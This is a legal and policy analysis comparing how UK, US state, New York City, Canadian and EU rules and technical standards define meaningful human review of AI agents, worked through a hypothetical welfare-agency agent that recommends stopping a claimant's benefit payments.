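California's privacy regulations contain the most concise definition of human review in this group. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) wrote them under the state's consumer privacy law. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must comply with the relevant part from 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

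The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes three conditions for such involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If all three hold, the rules on automated decisions don't apply.

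An earlier draft was much broader because it also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, which would describe most AI agents that write recommendations. The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that the agency narrowed the definition after public comments, to focus on the riskier use without any human involvement and to simplify compliance. The agency also dropped a requirement that businesses evaluate in their risk assessments whether human involvement was needed. It removed insurance, criminal justice and "essential goods and services" from the list of significant decisions, leaving lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The CPPA says it may revisit both definitions.

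As under the EU's Article 22, proper review by an employee before the decision exempts a covered business from several duties. Without that review, the business has to tell people about the technology in advance, explain its logic and the outcome on request, and in many cases let them opt out. It can avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human. The National Law Review explains that the person hearing the appeal must consider the information the consumer submits, know how to interpret the output and have the authority to change the decision.

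California's second condition requires the reviewer to analyse the output and "any other information that is relevant". That distinction is clear for a credit score, but less so when an agent supplies a memo with payslips, bank records and a calculation attached, because the attachments could be either part of the output or other information. If they count as other information, a reviewer can meet the condition without looking outside the agent's case file. The better reading is that relevance depends on the decision, not on what the agent collected. The reviewer would then sometimes have to look outside the file, and California would require more than the ICO's draft does.

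None of this would help the claimant in the welfare case. A CPPA fact sheet on an earlier draft says the privacy law generally doesn't apply to government agencies. The final list of significant decisions also doesn't include public benefits.

### New York City lets employers classify themselves

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, doesn't require human review. It requires an employer that uses an automated hiring or promotion tool to commission an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Whether the law covers a tool depends on how much weight a human gives to its output, which only the employer knows.

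The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. The city's implementing rules limit this phrase, which seems broad enough to cover a recommendation, to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. An employer is outside the law if its recruiters give a score and an interview equal weight, or if it merely believes they do.

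In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators examine the websites and job postings of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, which means fewer than 5 percent of the employers had published an audit. The researchers couldn't say how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer with no published audit might be violating it, might use no such tool, or might have decided that its tool doesn't count. They call this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits passed a common rule-of-thumb test for discrimination, which may mean that employers with worse results concluded that the law didn't apply to them.

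Enforcement has done little to resolve the doubt. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement department had surveyed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

A weakness of both the British and Californian rules is that an organisation claiming meaningful human review files nothing an outsider could check. The ICO's proposed records of human involvement would help, but only once someone asks to see them.

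### Colorado covers recommendations but reviews them later

Colorado's law has changed so often that older summaries are unreliable. The state passed a broad AI act in 2024, postponed it to 30 June 2026, and then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. Byte Back (2026) attributes the change to complaints about the act's breadth, cost and uncertainty. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 act, told CBS News (2026) that it was "pretty aggressive".

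The replacement is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI might delay the law.

The new law covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means that its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The Colorado General Assembly lists "recommending" as one way to affect the outcome, along with ranking, scoring and "meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made". This definition fits AI agents well, because an agent that carried out the whole investigation has certainly altered how the agency made the decision, even if the caseworker would have reached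 the same result alone.

Human review therefore doesn't automatically exempt an organisation from the law. The law firm ZwillGen contrasts this with California, but adds that an organisation might still claim exemption if a reviewer examined every output alongside the inputs and applied independent judgment. That argument seems weaker for an agent's recommendation than for a score, because the agent also determined the inputs.

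An agency could also try to avoid the law in other ways. The law exempts tools used solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review of administrative processing, so an agency could tell its agent to leave the recommendation out of the memo. A reviewer who read about a wage gap, an unanswered letter and a calculated debt would probably still conclude that payments should stop. A separate exclusion, for actions in which software summarises or presents information for human review, is narrower. It doesn't apply if the system produces an inference that materially influences the outcome, and a debt calculation could easily be such an inference. The law also excludes certain fraud-prevention activities, and an agency looking for overpayments might try to use that exclusion.

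Where the law applies, the organisation must give notice that it uses the technology. If the decision goes against the person, the organisation has thirty days to explain it and the technology's role in it. The person can then ask for wrong data to be corrected and request "meaningful human review", though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Wilson Sonsini's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026) points out that there is no right to opt out.

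That review has the best definition of any in this section. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. They must consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and must not "default to the system output". They also need to know the output's purpose, its material limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors behind it. In the welfare case, "primary evidence" would mean the employer's wage record rather than the agent's description of it. A caseworker who opened the record might see that the earnings all came from one summer.

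Unfortunately, Colorado doesn't require anyone to carry out this review before the payments stop, and claimants get it only if they ask. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 an organisation will usually have sixty days to fix a violation first. The attorney general must adopt rules on human review by 1 January 2027, which could narrow the "commercially reasonable" loophole.

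The law covers public benefits, among other areas, but its duties fall on a "person doing business in Colorado". It is doubtful whether a state welfare agency qualifies. A company that ran the AI agent for the agency would be more likely to qualify.

### Rules under which a human must decide

California is much stricter about health insurance. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Any software the insurer uses in the process must also take the individual patient into account and can't rely solely on data about groups.

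SB 1120 still allows an agent to recommend refusing treatment, so an insurer may have one read the records and draft a denial. Unlike a lender under the privacy regulations, the insurer cannot replace the reviewer with notices or appeals. SB 1120 also specifies who is competent to review, which the general rules leave to the organisation. It doesn't set a minimum time per case. A physician who signs a draft after a few seconds would break the duty to consider the patient's circumstances, but this would be very hard to prove from the signature.

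The requirements in Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making depend on how much harm a decision could do. The directive is a government policy, not a statute, and has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers any technology that "either assists or replaces" the judgment of human decision-makers, so it applies even when a caseworker makes the final decision.

Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and any effects are brief and reversible. Level IV decisions have a very high impact and irreversible effects. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, the department must define how humans take part in the process, and a human must make the final decision.

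The requirement that people be involved during the process is unusual and well suited to AI agents. A department could meet it by having an official approve the letter to the claimant before the agent sends it, or check the address when no reply comes. Either step might catch the hospital case, which someone reviewing the finished memo could easily miss.

The drawback is that the department scores its own system. Levels I to IV each cover a quarter of the possible impact score, and a department that earns at least 80 percent of the available points for mitigation measures gets a 15 percent deduction. A system with a raw score of 55 percent starts at level III, but the deduction lowers it to level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. Testing and consultation before launch don't replace a person looking at the claimant's case, though it is sensible to reward such precautions.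 Outsiders can at least read the published assessments and challenge the answers, which they can't do when a New York employer privately decides that its tool is exempt.

### The welfare case under each test

The table applies each jurisdiction's rules as if the agency operated there. The agency's agent sends a caseworker a memo recommending that payments stop, and they stop only if the caseworker approves.

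| Rule | Does the memo trigger it? | What must the caseworker do? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Only if the caseworker's involvement isn't meaningful | Under the ICO's draft, assess every case before payments stop, with training, authority and attention to the underlying data |
| California privacy regulations | No, because they generally exclude government agencies and don't list benefits | Nothing. A lender's reviewer must interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information and be able to change the decision |
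| New York City Local Law 144 | No, because it covers only hiring and promotion | Nothing, and the law requires no human review from employers either |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Perhaps, if the agency or its contractor is "doing business" and no exclusion applies | Nothing beforehand. If the claimant asks, a trained reviewer considers the primary evidence without defaulting to the memo |
| California SB 1120 | No, because it covers only health insurers | Nothing. An insurer's clinician must decide from the patient's history and circumstances |
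| Canada's directive | Yes, if the benefit is federal | Make the final decision if the system is at level III or IV |

Suppose the caseworker, who used to approve memos unread, starts opening the wage records and sometimes changes the result. In the UK, Article 22A no longer covers the decision, so the claimant loses its safeguards just as the review becomes useful. In Colorado, if the law covers the agency, the memo would normally still influence the decision, so the claimant would still get an explanation and could request another review. In Canada, the department's duties don't change. The Canadian and Colorado approach is better for claimants, because even a careful caseworker will miss some errors, and claimants need a way to challenge them.

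The British and Californian approach gives organisations a reason to pay for careful review, since it relieves them of other duties. But the strength of that incentive depends on how likely someone is to check, and most of the employers who spoke to the ICO had claimed the relief without reviewing carefully. None of the six rules sets a minimum catch rate, so an agency can comply with any of them without knowing how many wrong memos its caseworkers stop.

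## What the EU AI Act requires of systems and the people overseeing them

The EU's AI Act regulates both the provider, which develops an AI system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the welfare case, a software company would usually be the provider and the agency the deployer. Most of the duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, these duties don't stop applying just because a caseworker makes the final decision.

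### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out two ways a system can become high-risk. The first is by being a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, as medical devices do. The second depends on the system's purpose, and Annex III lists the relevant uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and access to essential services such as credit and public benefits.

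The benefits entry covers systems that public authorities use to judge whether someone is eligible for a benefit, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" one. It clearly covers the welfare agent, which recommends stopping payments and calculates what the claimant owes. The European Commission gives a similar example of a system that analyses unemployment claims and makes a recommendation to a case handler. The Commission also includes systems that only flag applications for possible fraud, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal even though a person investigates.

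According to the Commission, human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system whose purpose is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, because it doesn't change that purpose. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing that oversight exempted a system from the requirement. On this point the Act is closer to the Colorado and Canadian rules than to the British and Californian ones. An agency can't change a system's classification by exaggerating what its caseworkers do.

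The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This is awkward for AI agents, which companies often sell for almost any office task. If the provider presents an agent as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them.

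The agency might buy the agent and use it to check claimants' wages even though the provider has properly excluded benefit decisions. By changing the agent's purpose, the agency can legally become its provider. It would then have to meet the design requirements for high-risk systems, although it may know very little about how the agent works.

### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III. A system can qualify if its provider intends it to do one of four things:

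- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment

The European Commission rejects the argument that the provider of a memo-writing agent would probably make, which is that the last of these applies because the caseworker makes the assessment. In the Commission's view, software that finds the relevant legal provisions for a case handler may be preparatory, but software that produces a specific recommendation or evaluates the case "plays a decisive role".

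Leaving the recommendation out of the memo, as an agency could try in Colorado, might not make the system exempt either. A chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age can be exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk. A memo that ended with the debt calculation would look more like an evaluation than like a statement of the claimant's age.

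The provider also cannot divide the agent into a record matcher, a letter writer and a calculator, and claim the exemption for each. If the parts together materially influence a decision about someone, the Commission treats them as one system. It expressly includes "agentic AI systems" whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This seems right, because sending a letter in the welfare case does little harm by itself, and the harm comes when another component treats the lack of a reply as an answer.

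A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling. Sorting people by age isn't necessarily profiling, because it needn't involve any prediction or judgment about them. Comparing two income figures might not be profiling either, but an agent that concludes from them that a claimant probably hid earnings is judging her economic situation and reliability.

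The exemption is broader for tools that summarise. The European Commission would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for a benefit decision, because it does nothing else and the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. A busy case handler may well read only the summary. If the summary omits a relapse, the omission could decide the claim, even though the software legally counts as having no material influence on the decision.

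Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) identified this weakness in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* before the draft appeared. People can over-rely even on a system that only supports a decision, but the exemption's conditions don't account for this. Once a system is exempt, the Act's duty to counter automation bias no longer applies to it. They suggest providers should have to address that duty before claiming the exemption.

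Providers assess for themselves whether their system is exempt from the high-risk rules. They must document their reasoning and register the system in a public EU database, where others can find the entry and question it. Registration remains mandatory after this year's amendments, though providers must submit less information, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. An authority can later reclassify the system and penalise a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

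All of these readings are provisional because they rest on draft guidelines, and even the final version will not bind the courts. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. Its AI Act service desk page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, gives 23 July as the end of the consultation and still describes the text as a draft. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD, states that there is no formal timetable for adopting a final version.

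### Five abilities the system must support

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Oversight measures must be in proportion to the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy, so an agent that writes to claimants should need more oversight than a system that only produces a risk score. Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

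The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. The welfare agent's provider might disclose that the agent often misreads seasonal earnings, and give the agency a record of every search, letter and calculation. But an agent can take different steps for each claimant, so a caseworker can infer little from an overall accuracy of 95 percent about a case in which the agent consulted an unusual payroll database. Some anomalies also can't be detected from any single file. A caseworker who reads that one claimant didn't reply has no reason to suspect that half the letters to one housing estate are going missing.

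*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. An agent might still meet them if its provider fixes its version, logs its steps and tests it again after every update. The paper also urges providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. For the welfare agent, this inventory would at least show that the agent writes to claimants, which the agency might otherwise regard as a clerical detail.

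The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Act emphasizes this for systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, as the welfare agent does. The simplest measure is a warning on the screen. A better one would point out weaknesses in the particular memo, such as the agent's lack of proof that the letter arrived. Even then, a caseworker can know that she may be trusting the memo too much and still have no way to find out that the claimant was in hospital.

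The next ability is to interpret the output correctly. Caseworkers need some training to know what an 80 percent risk means, but they can misread a memo too. "The claimant failed to respond" is easy to read, but it could describe someone who ignored a letter or someone who never received it. To interpret it, the caseworker needs to see which statements come straight from a record and which the agent inferred, with a link to the evidence for each. The links help her check what is in the memo, but they don't help with records the agent never opened, and a provider can't list every source that might have mattered.

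The people overseeing the system must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A reject button lets the caseworker disregard a memo. To handle the case without the agent, she also needs access to the wage records, the knowledge to calculate an overpayment, and the time to do it. If the agency dismissed the staff who used to do this work, it may be unable to handle cases without the agent, even if its manual allows it.

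Reversing a decision is even harder when the system has already acted on it. A bank can ignore a credit score and nothing further happens. But the welfare agent has already sent its letter by the time the caseworker rejects the memo, and a worried claimant may have cancelled a lease or borrowed money. The agency can restore her benefit and write to apologise, but it can't undo those choices. One sensible response would be to make the agent get approval before any step the agency couldn't easily reverse.

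Finally, someone must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Simply switching off the welfare agent could be dangerous. If it has written to 600 claimants, their deadlines will keep running while their replies go unread. A safe stop would freeze the deadlines, keep payments going and pass the open cases to staff. Only the agency can make sure enough staff are available to take over, even if the provider builds the button.

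### Approving a case and overseeing a system

A stop button is of little use to the caseworker in the example because the agent has finished its work by the time she receives the memo. Her job is to approve or reject one case, whereas Article 14 is mainly about overseeing the system, which means watching how the agent behaves across cases and being able to change or stop it.

An agency could have a caseworker review every memo, interpret each one well and reject the bad ones, and still fall short of what the Act expects if nobody monitored the letters or knew how to halt the agent safely. Monitoring without case review would also leave a gap, because a supervisor with a good dashboard might notice that reply rates had collapsed in one district but would not know that a particular claimant was in hospital.

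The Act refers to the "natural persons", in the plural, to whom oversight is assigned, so an agency can sensibly divide the work. Caseworkers could interpret and reject the system's outputs, while a supervisor could monitor the system and stop it if necessary. They would need to talk to each other. A caseworker who rejects three memos for the same payroll error has found a fault in the system, but that doesn't help other claimants if her rejections are only archived.

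Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Its wording could allow an agent to stop a claimant's payments by itself while trained staff watched and could intervene in any case, but Article 22 of the GDPR would then apply. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can still count as automated under SCHUFA even if the provider and deployer have met their oversight duties under the AI Act, because that depends on how strongly the decision draws on the system's output. An agency therefore has to check its oversight arrangements against the AI Act and, separately, its handling of each claimant's case against the GDPR.

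The exception is Article 14(5), which requires case-by-case approval for remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing something like a face with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

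That waiver could remove the second check in a case like the wrongful arrest in Detroit, where it would be most valuable. The rule also doesn't cover identity errors by the welfare agent. If the agent attaches another person's wages to a claimant because they share a name and a birthday, she could lose her benefit, yet one caseworker's approval would satisfy Article 14.

### What the agency owes its staff and the claimant

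Deployers have their own duties under Article 26. The agency must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the agent, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and ensure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the agent's purpose. If it has reason to think the agent poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend the agent's use.

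McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says who the human in the loop is, or how to do the job or enforce it. This is slightly overstated, since Article 26 does describe the person's qualities. But it doesn't specify a caseload, a minimum time per file or a test of competence. The "necessary support" it requires could range from an hour with the payroll records to a phone number for the software company.

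The agency must also tell people when it uses a high-risk Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them. People who don't know that an agent was involved are unlikely to request the explanation that Article 86 gives them a right to. The right applies when the agency bases a decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency must then give her "clear and meaningful" explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

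Article 86 would partly fill the gap that Article 22 of the GDPR leaves when a caseworker makes the decision, because a caseworker who relies on the memo is still deciding on the basis of the agent's output. The claimant might learn that the agent had compared her records, received no reply and calculated the debt.

But she might not learn enough to correct the mistake. An agency could describe the agent's role accurately without mentioning that the agent had spread her summer earnings over the whole year. A court might regard this averaging as one of the decision's "main elements", and it should, because the debt depends on it. Article 86 also gives her no right to a new decision or to a hearing before someone else. She would need an ordinary appeal or another law to get either.

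### Who is responsible for automation bias

The duty to help people remain aware of automation bias appears only in Article 14, which is addressed to providers. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this misplaces much of the responsibility. Psychological research links the bias to interface design and how information is presented, which the provider controls, but also to tiredness, workload, training, task complexity and whether people are accountable for the outcome. Providers can do little about some of these factors, such as a caseworker's workload.

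Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that providers will treat the duty as one of notification, adding a page on automation bias to the manual and doing nothing more. To close the gap, they read Article 26 together with Article 14. If deployers must give overseers the necessary training and support, and automation bias is serious enough for the Act to name it, then deployers should have to address the causes they control. This reading is plausible, as they say, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, and an agency facing a fine would point that out.

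Laux and Ruschemeier defend a more demanding reading of the Act. Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee the system effectively. They argue that the word "effective" is meaningless if nobody checks whether a warning has any effect. On this view, a provider whose warnings fail to reduce over-reliance hasn't complied, even if every caseworker has read them.

This reading is persuasive when applied to the provider's design. A provider that has never watched caseworkers use its memos can hardly know that they can oversee the agent effectively. But the Act requires a system that people *can* oversee, not that they succeed in every office. If trained caseworkers catch most errors when they have twenty minutes per memo, and the agency gives them two minutes, the agency is mainly at fault.

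The Act provides a way to connect the two sets of duties. Article 14(3) lets a provider specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow the instructions. The provider could therefore state that a caseworker should review no more than fifteen memos a day, and the agency would have to take this limit seriously. But the provider is selling the agent partly on the promise of saving staff time, and a competitor whose manual doesn't mention workloads will look cheaper.

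Proving a breach would be difficult too. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single bad decision is rarely enough to show automation bias, and that re-enacting the work as an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information given to reviewers and check time stamps for signs of inattention. A caseworker who approved a thirty-page file in nine seconds, for example, probably didn't read it.

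People sometimes disagree about which decisions were wrong. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier research, a hiring system's provider sets a fairness threshold under which a minority group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. This signals unfairness by the provider's measure, but the employer may still judge the process fair, and neither judgment automatically determines the outcome under EU discrimination law. In the welfare case, there is a right answer about when the claimant earned her wages, but reasonable officials could disagree about how long to wait for a reply.

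Pushing reviewers to be more suspicious can also lead to mistakes. A provider worried about Article 14 might design its memos to cast doubt on every recommendation, and caseworkers would then reject more of the correct ones. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias alone may reflect a choice to tolerate human mistakes as long as humans stay in control. That choice is easier to defend when a wrong rejection lets a benefit continue than when it causes someone to lose one. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer the technical standards now in preparation to refer to current research on all the relevant biases, including the tendency to distrust algorithms even when they are more accurate.

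### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the law firm COBALT, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. It is separate from the proposal to amend the GDPR, which is still under negotiation. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the welfare agent, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards.

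A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, and COBALT notes that the regulation doesn't explain what counts as such a change. This uncertainty is serious for agents, because a provider might replace the underlying language model twice a year, or connect the agent to a new database, without calling either a redesign. A new model should often count as a significant change, since it can alter which claimants receive letters and what the memos conclude.

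Systems intended for public authorities must comply by a deadline even if they are not redesigned. The European Commission's May draft gave the deadline as 2 August 2030, but it was written before the EU adopted the Omnibus. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), it is unclear whether the amendments delay the dates for public authorities. An agency that bought its AI agent early might therefore not have to comply until 2030, so a claimant who loses her benefit in 2028 may have to rely on the GDPR and national law.

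There is also little official guidance on overseeing agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, the European Commission describes its regulatory considerations on agents as "only preliminary at this stage". In its draft guidelines, the Commission explains when an agent is high-risk but leaves the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, to later guidelines. Until those appear, providers must decide for themselves what counts as a safe stop or a correct interpretation for a system that investigates a case before anyone reviews it.

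## What standards and guidance for AI agents say about human review

Technical standards exist partly to fill in details that a law leaves open, such as what counts as a safe stop. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says these European standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications. Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight to be "effective", which an auditor can't easily check. But if a standard requires the agency to keep a training record for every caseworker, the auditor can ask to see the records. The risk is that organisations put their effort into whatever is easiest to document.

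Following a European standard can also give a provider a legal advantage. The European Commission explains in its request to the standards bodies that once a standard's reference is published in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. An authority that disagrees must then show that the system does not meet them. A weak standard on human oversight could therefore do harm, because a provider could meet it easily and still benefit from the presumption.

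Standards and guidance can require different things of human review. The minimum is that a reviewer exists, which the welfare agency could satisfy by putting a caseworker's name on every memo. They can also require the conditions for good review, such as training, authority, time and access to the wage records. The hardest requirement to meet is evidence that review catches errors, because the agency would have to measure what share of errors its caseworkers catch.

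### General standards for managing AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Speeki's *Human oversight in the age of AI agents* highlights two of its provisions. Govern 2.1 calls for clear, documented roles and lines of communication in managing AI risk. Map 3.5 calls for organisations to define, assess and document their human oversight processes.

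Under Map 3.5, the agency could "assess" its process by giving caseworkers memos with known errors and counting how many they reject, or by having a manager read the written procedure and judge it adequate. Map 3.5 also doesn't require a person to approve each case, and neither provision mentions approval fatigue, the decline in attention when someone is repeatedly asked for approval.

Speeki also describes a paper from Berkeley that adds guidance for agents to NIST's framework. The paper warns that people may trust an agent too much if it writes in natural language, calls itself "I" and has a consistent personality. A sentence in the welfare memo such as "I checked her wage records and found a gap" may sound like a colleague's report even if the agent matched the wrong records.

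ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and an outside auditor can certify an organisation against it. Sprinto, which sells compliance software, says an organisation must show who can intervene and how, and support this with records of real actions, approvals and training. Auditors also expect defined roles, routes for escalating problems and periodic reviews, with closer human control where a system could do more harm.

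Sprinto says the standard doesn't always require a reviewer. An organisation can choose to have a person in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop, and the auditor checks whether it has justified the choice. The welfare agency would have trouble justifying leaving people out of the loop. But a log of 10,000 approvals by its caseworkers wouldn't show whether they should have approved those memos.

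The Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC 42001 came out in May 2026, after European standards bodies adopted the text as a European standard. It can create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act only if the EU also publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal.

*Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), a separate ISO/IEC project numbered 42105, covers human control and monitoring of AI systems in all types of organisation. It reached the ballot stage as a draft international standard in November 2025, and Germany's standards institute, DIN, took comments on the draft until 16 February 2026. The document offers guidance and does not set requirements.

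### The European standard meant to support Article 14

The most important of these documents for the AI Act is prEN 18229-3, a draft standard on human oversight from CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists it as under development. DIN published the draft in Germany on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. It is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it is aimed more at the software company than the welfare agency.

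DIN sells the draft of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from €105.20 and publishes the contents list for free. The list is promising because its headings cover many of the weak points that Laux and Ruschemeier identified in the Act. Two clauses are called "Overload and conflict" and "Testing for automation bias". Others concern training material, limits on residual risk when the provider leaves oversight measures to the deployer, and the ability to disregard, override or reverse an output.

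However, a heading doesn't specify what a provider must do. "Testing for automation bias" could mean an experiment in which caseworkers review memos containing planted errors, or a questionnaire about whether they know what automation bias is. Only the experiment would let the provider estimate what share of errors reviewers catch. Similarly, "overload" could refer to a firm limit on cases per reviewer or to a paragraph in the manual.

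The draft groups oversight measures under retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. None of these headings refers to a person approving each decision before it takes effect, as the welfare caseworker does. This omission would be consistent with Article 14, which requires case-by-case approval only for remote biometric identification. The draft has a separate part on those systems, with headings on reviewers' independence from each other and the competence they must have.

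The final version may also appear before CEN and CENELEC have dealt with all the criticism of the draft. In October 2025 they decided to speed up their work on AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the enquiry outcome is positive and the formal vote is skipped, comments are left for the next version. They describe this as exceptional and temporary. If prEN 18229-3 takes this route, a September objection that the overload clause was too weak might not be addressed until the second edition.

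EN 18286, a related standard on quality management, has had legal effect since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It also addresses human oversight, as CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes, but as part of how an organisation manages its AI systems throughout their life cycle. The EU asked for human oversight to be covered as a separate subject, so a provider that follows EN 18286 shouldn't assume that the presumption of conformity extends to whether caseworkers can oversee its agent.

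### Singapore's framework for agents

Most of these texts apply to AI systems in general, but Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written one specifically for agents. IMDA launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, and it is much more specific about approval points than the general standards.

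IMDA recommends that organisations define checkpoints where the agent needs a person's approval. These can include high-stakes decisions; irreversible actions, such as making payments, permanently deleting data and sending communications; unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work; and limits that users set.

If sending a letter needed approval in the welfare case, a caseworker would be involved before the deadline started running, not just when the finished memo arrived. She could check the address or allow more time. She might still not know that the claimant was in hospital, but she could ask before anyone treated the lack of a reply as an answer.

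The checkpoint has to work even if the agent doesn't cooperate. IMDA prefers controls built into the system over written instructions to the agent, especially for riskier actions. It also suggests denying an action by default if no human supervisor is reachable, so a caseworker's absence would delay the letter rather than allow it to be sent without review. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes software with built-in checkpoints where the agent's work pauses until a person responds. These checkpoints can't guarantee that the person thinks before responding.

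IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale, and it warns that reviewers are still prone to "alert fatigue" and automation bias. It advises organisations to keep approval requests short and clear, and to include useful information such as the risk or a confidence score. For high-risk actions, organisations can require reviewers to write down their reasons before approving or rejecting. Requiring reasons for both avoids the imbalance DLA Piper warned about, in which reviewers have to justify only disagreement.

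A case study of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, shows how a company might reduce the number of approval requests. CodeBuddy can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, and permission to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. CodeBuddy can require approval again for a command that looks suspicious, even if the user approved a similar one before.

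Standing permission is sensible for routine work on a prototype but would be risky for benefit letters. Suppose a caseworker approves one letter with a fourteen-day deadline, and the agency treats this as permission for all letters of the same type. The next claimant's letter might go to an old address without the software detecting anything unusual. The agency would have reduced approval fatigue, but it would also have removed the review in which someone might have noticed the error.

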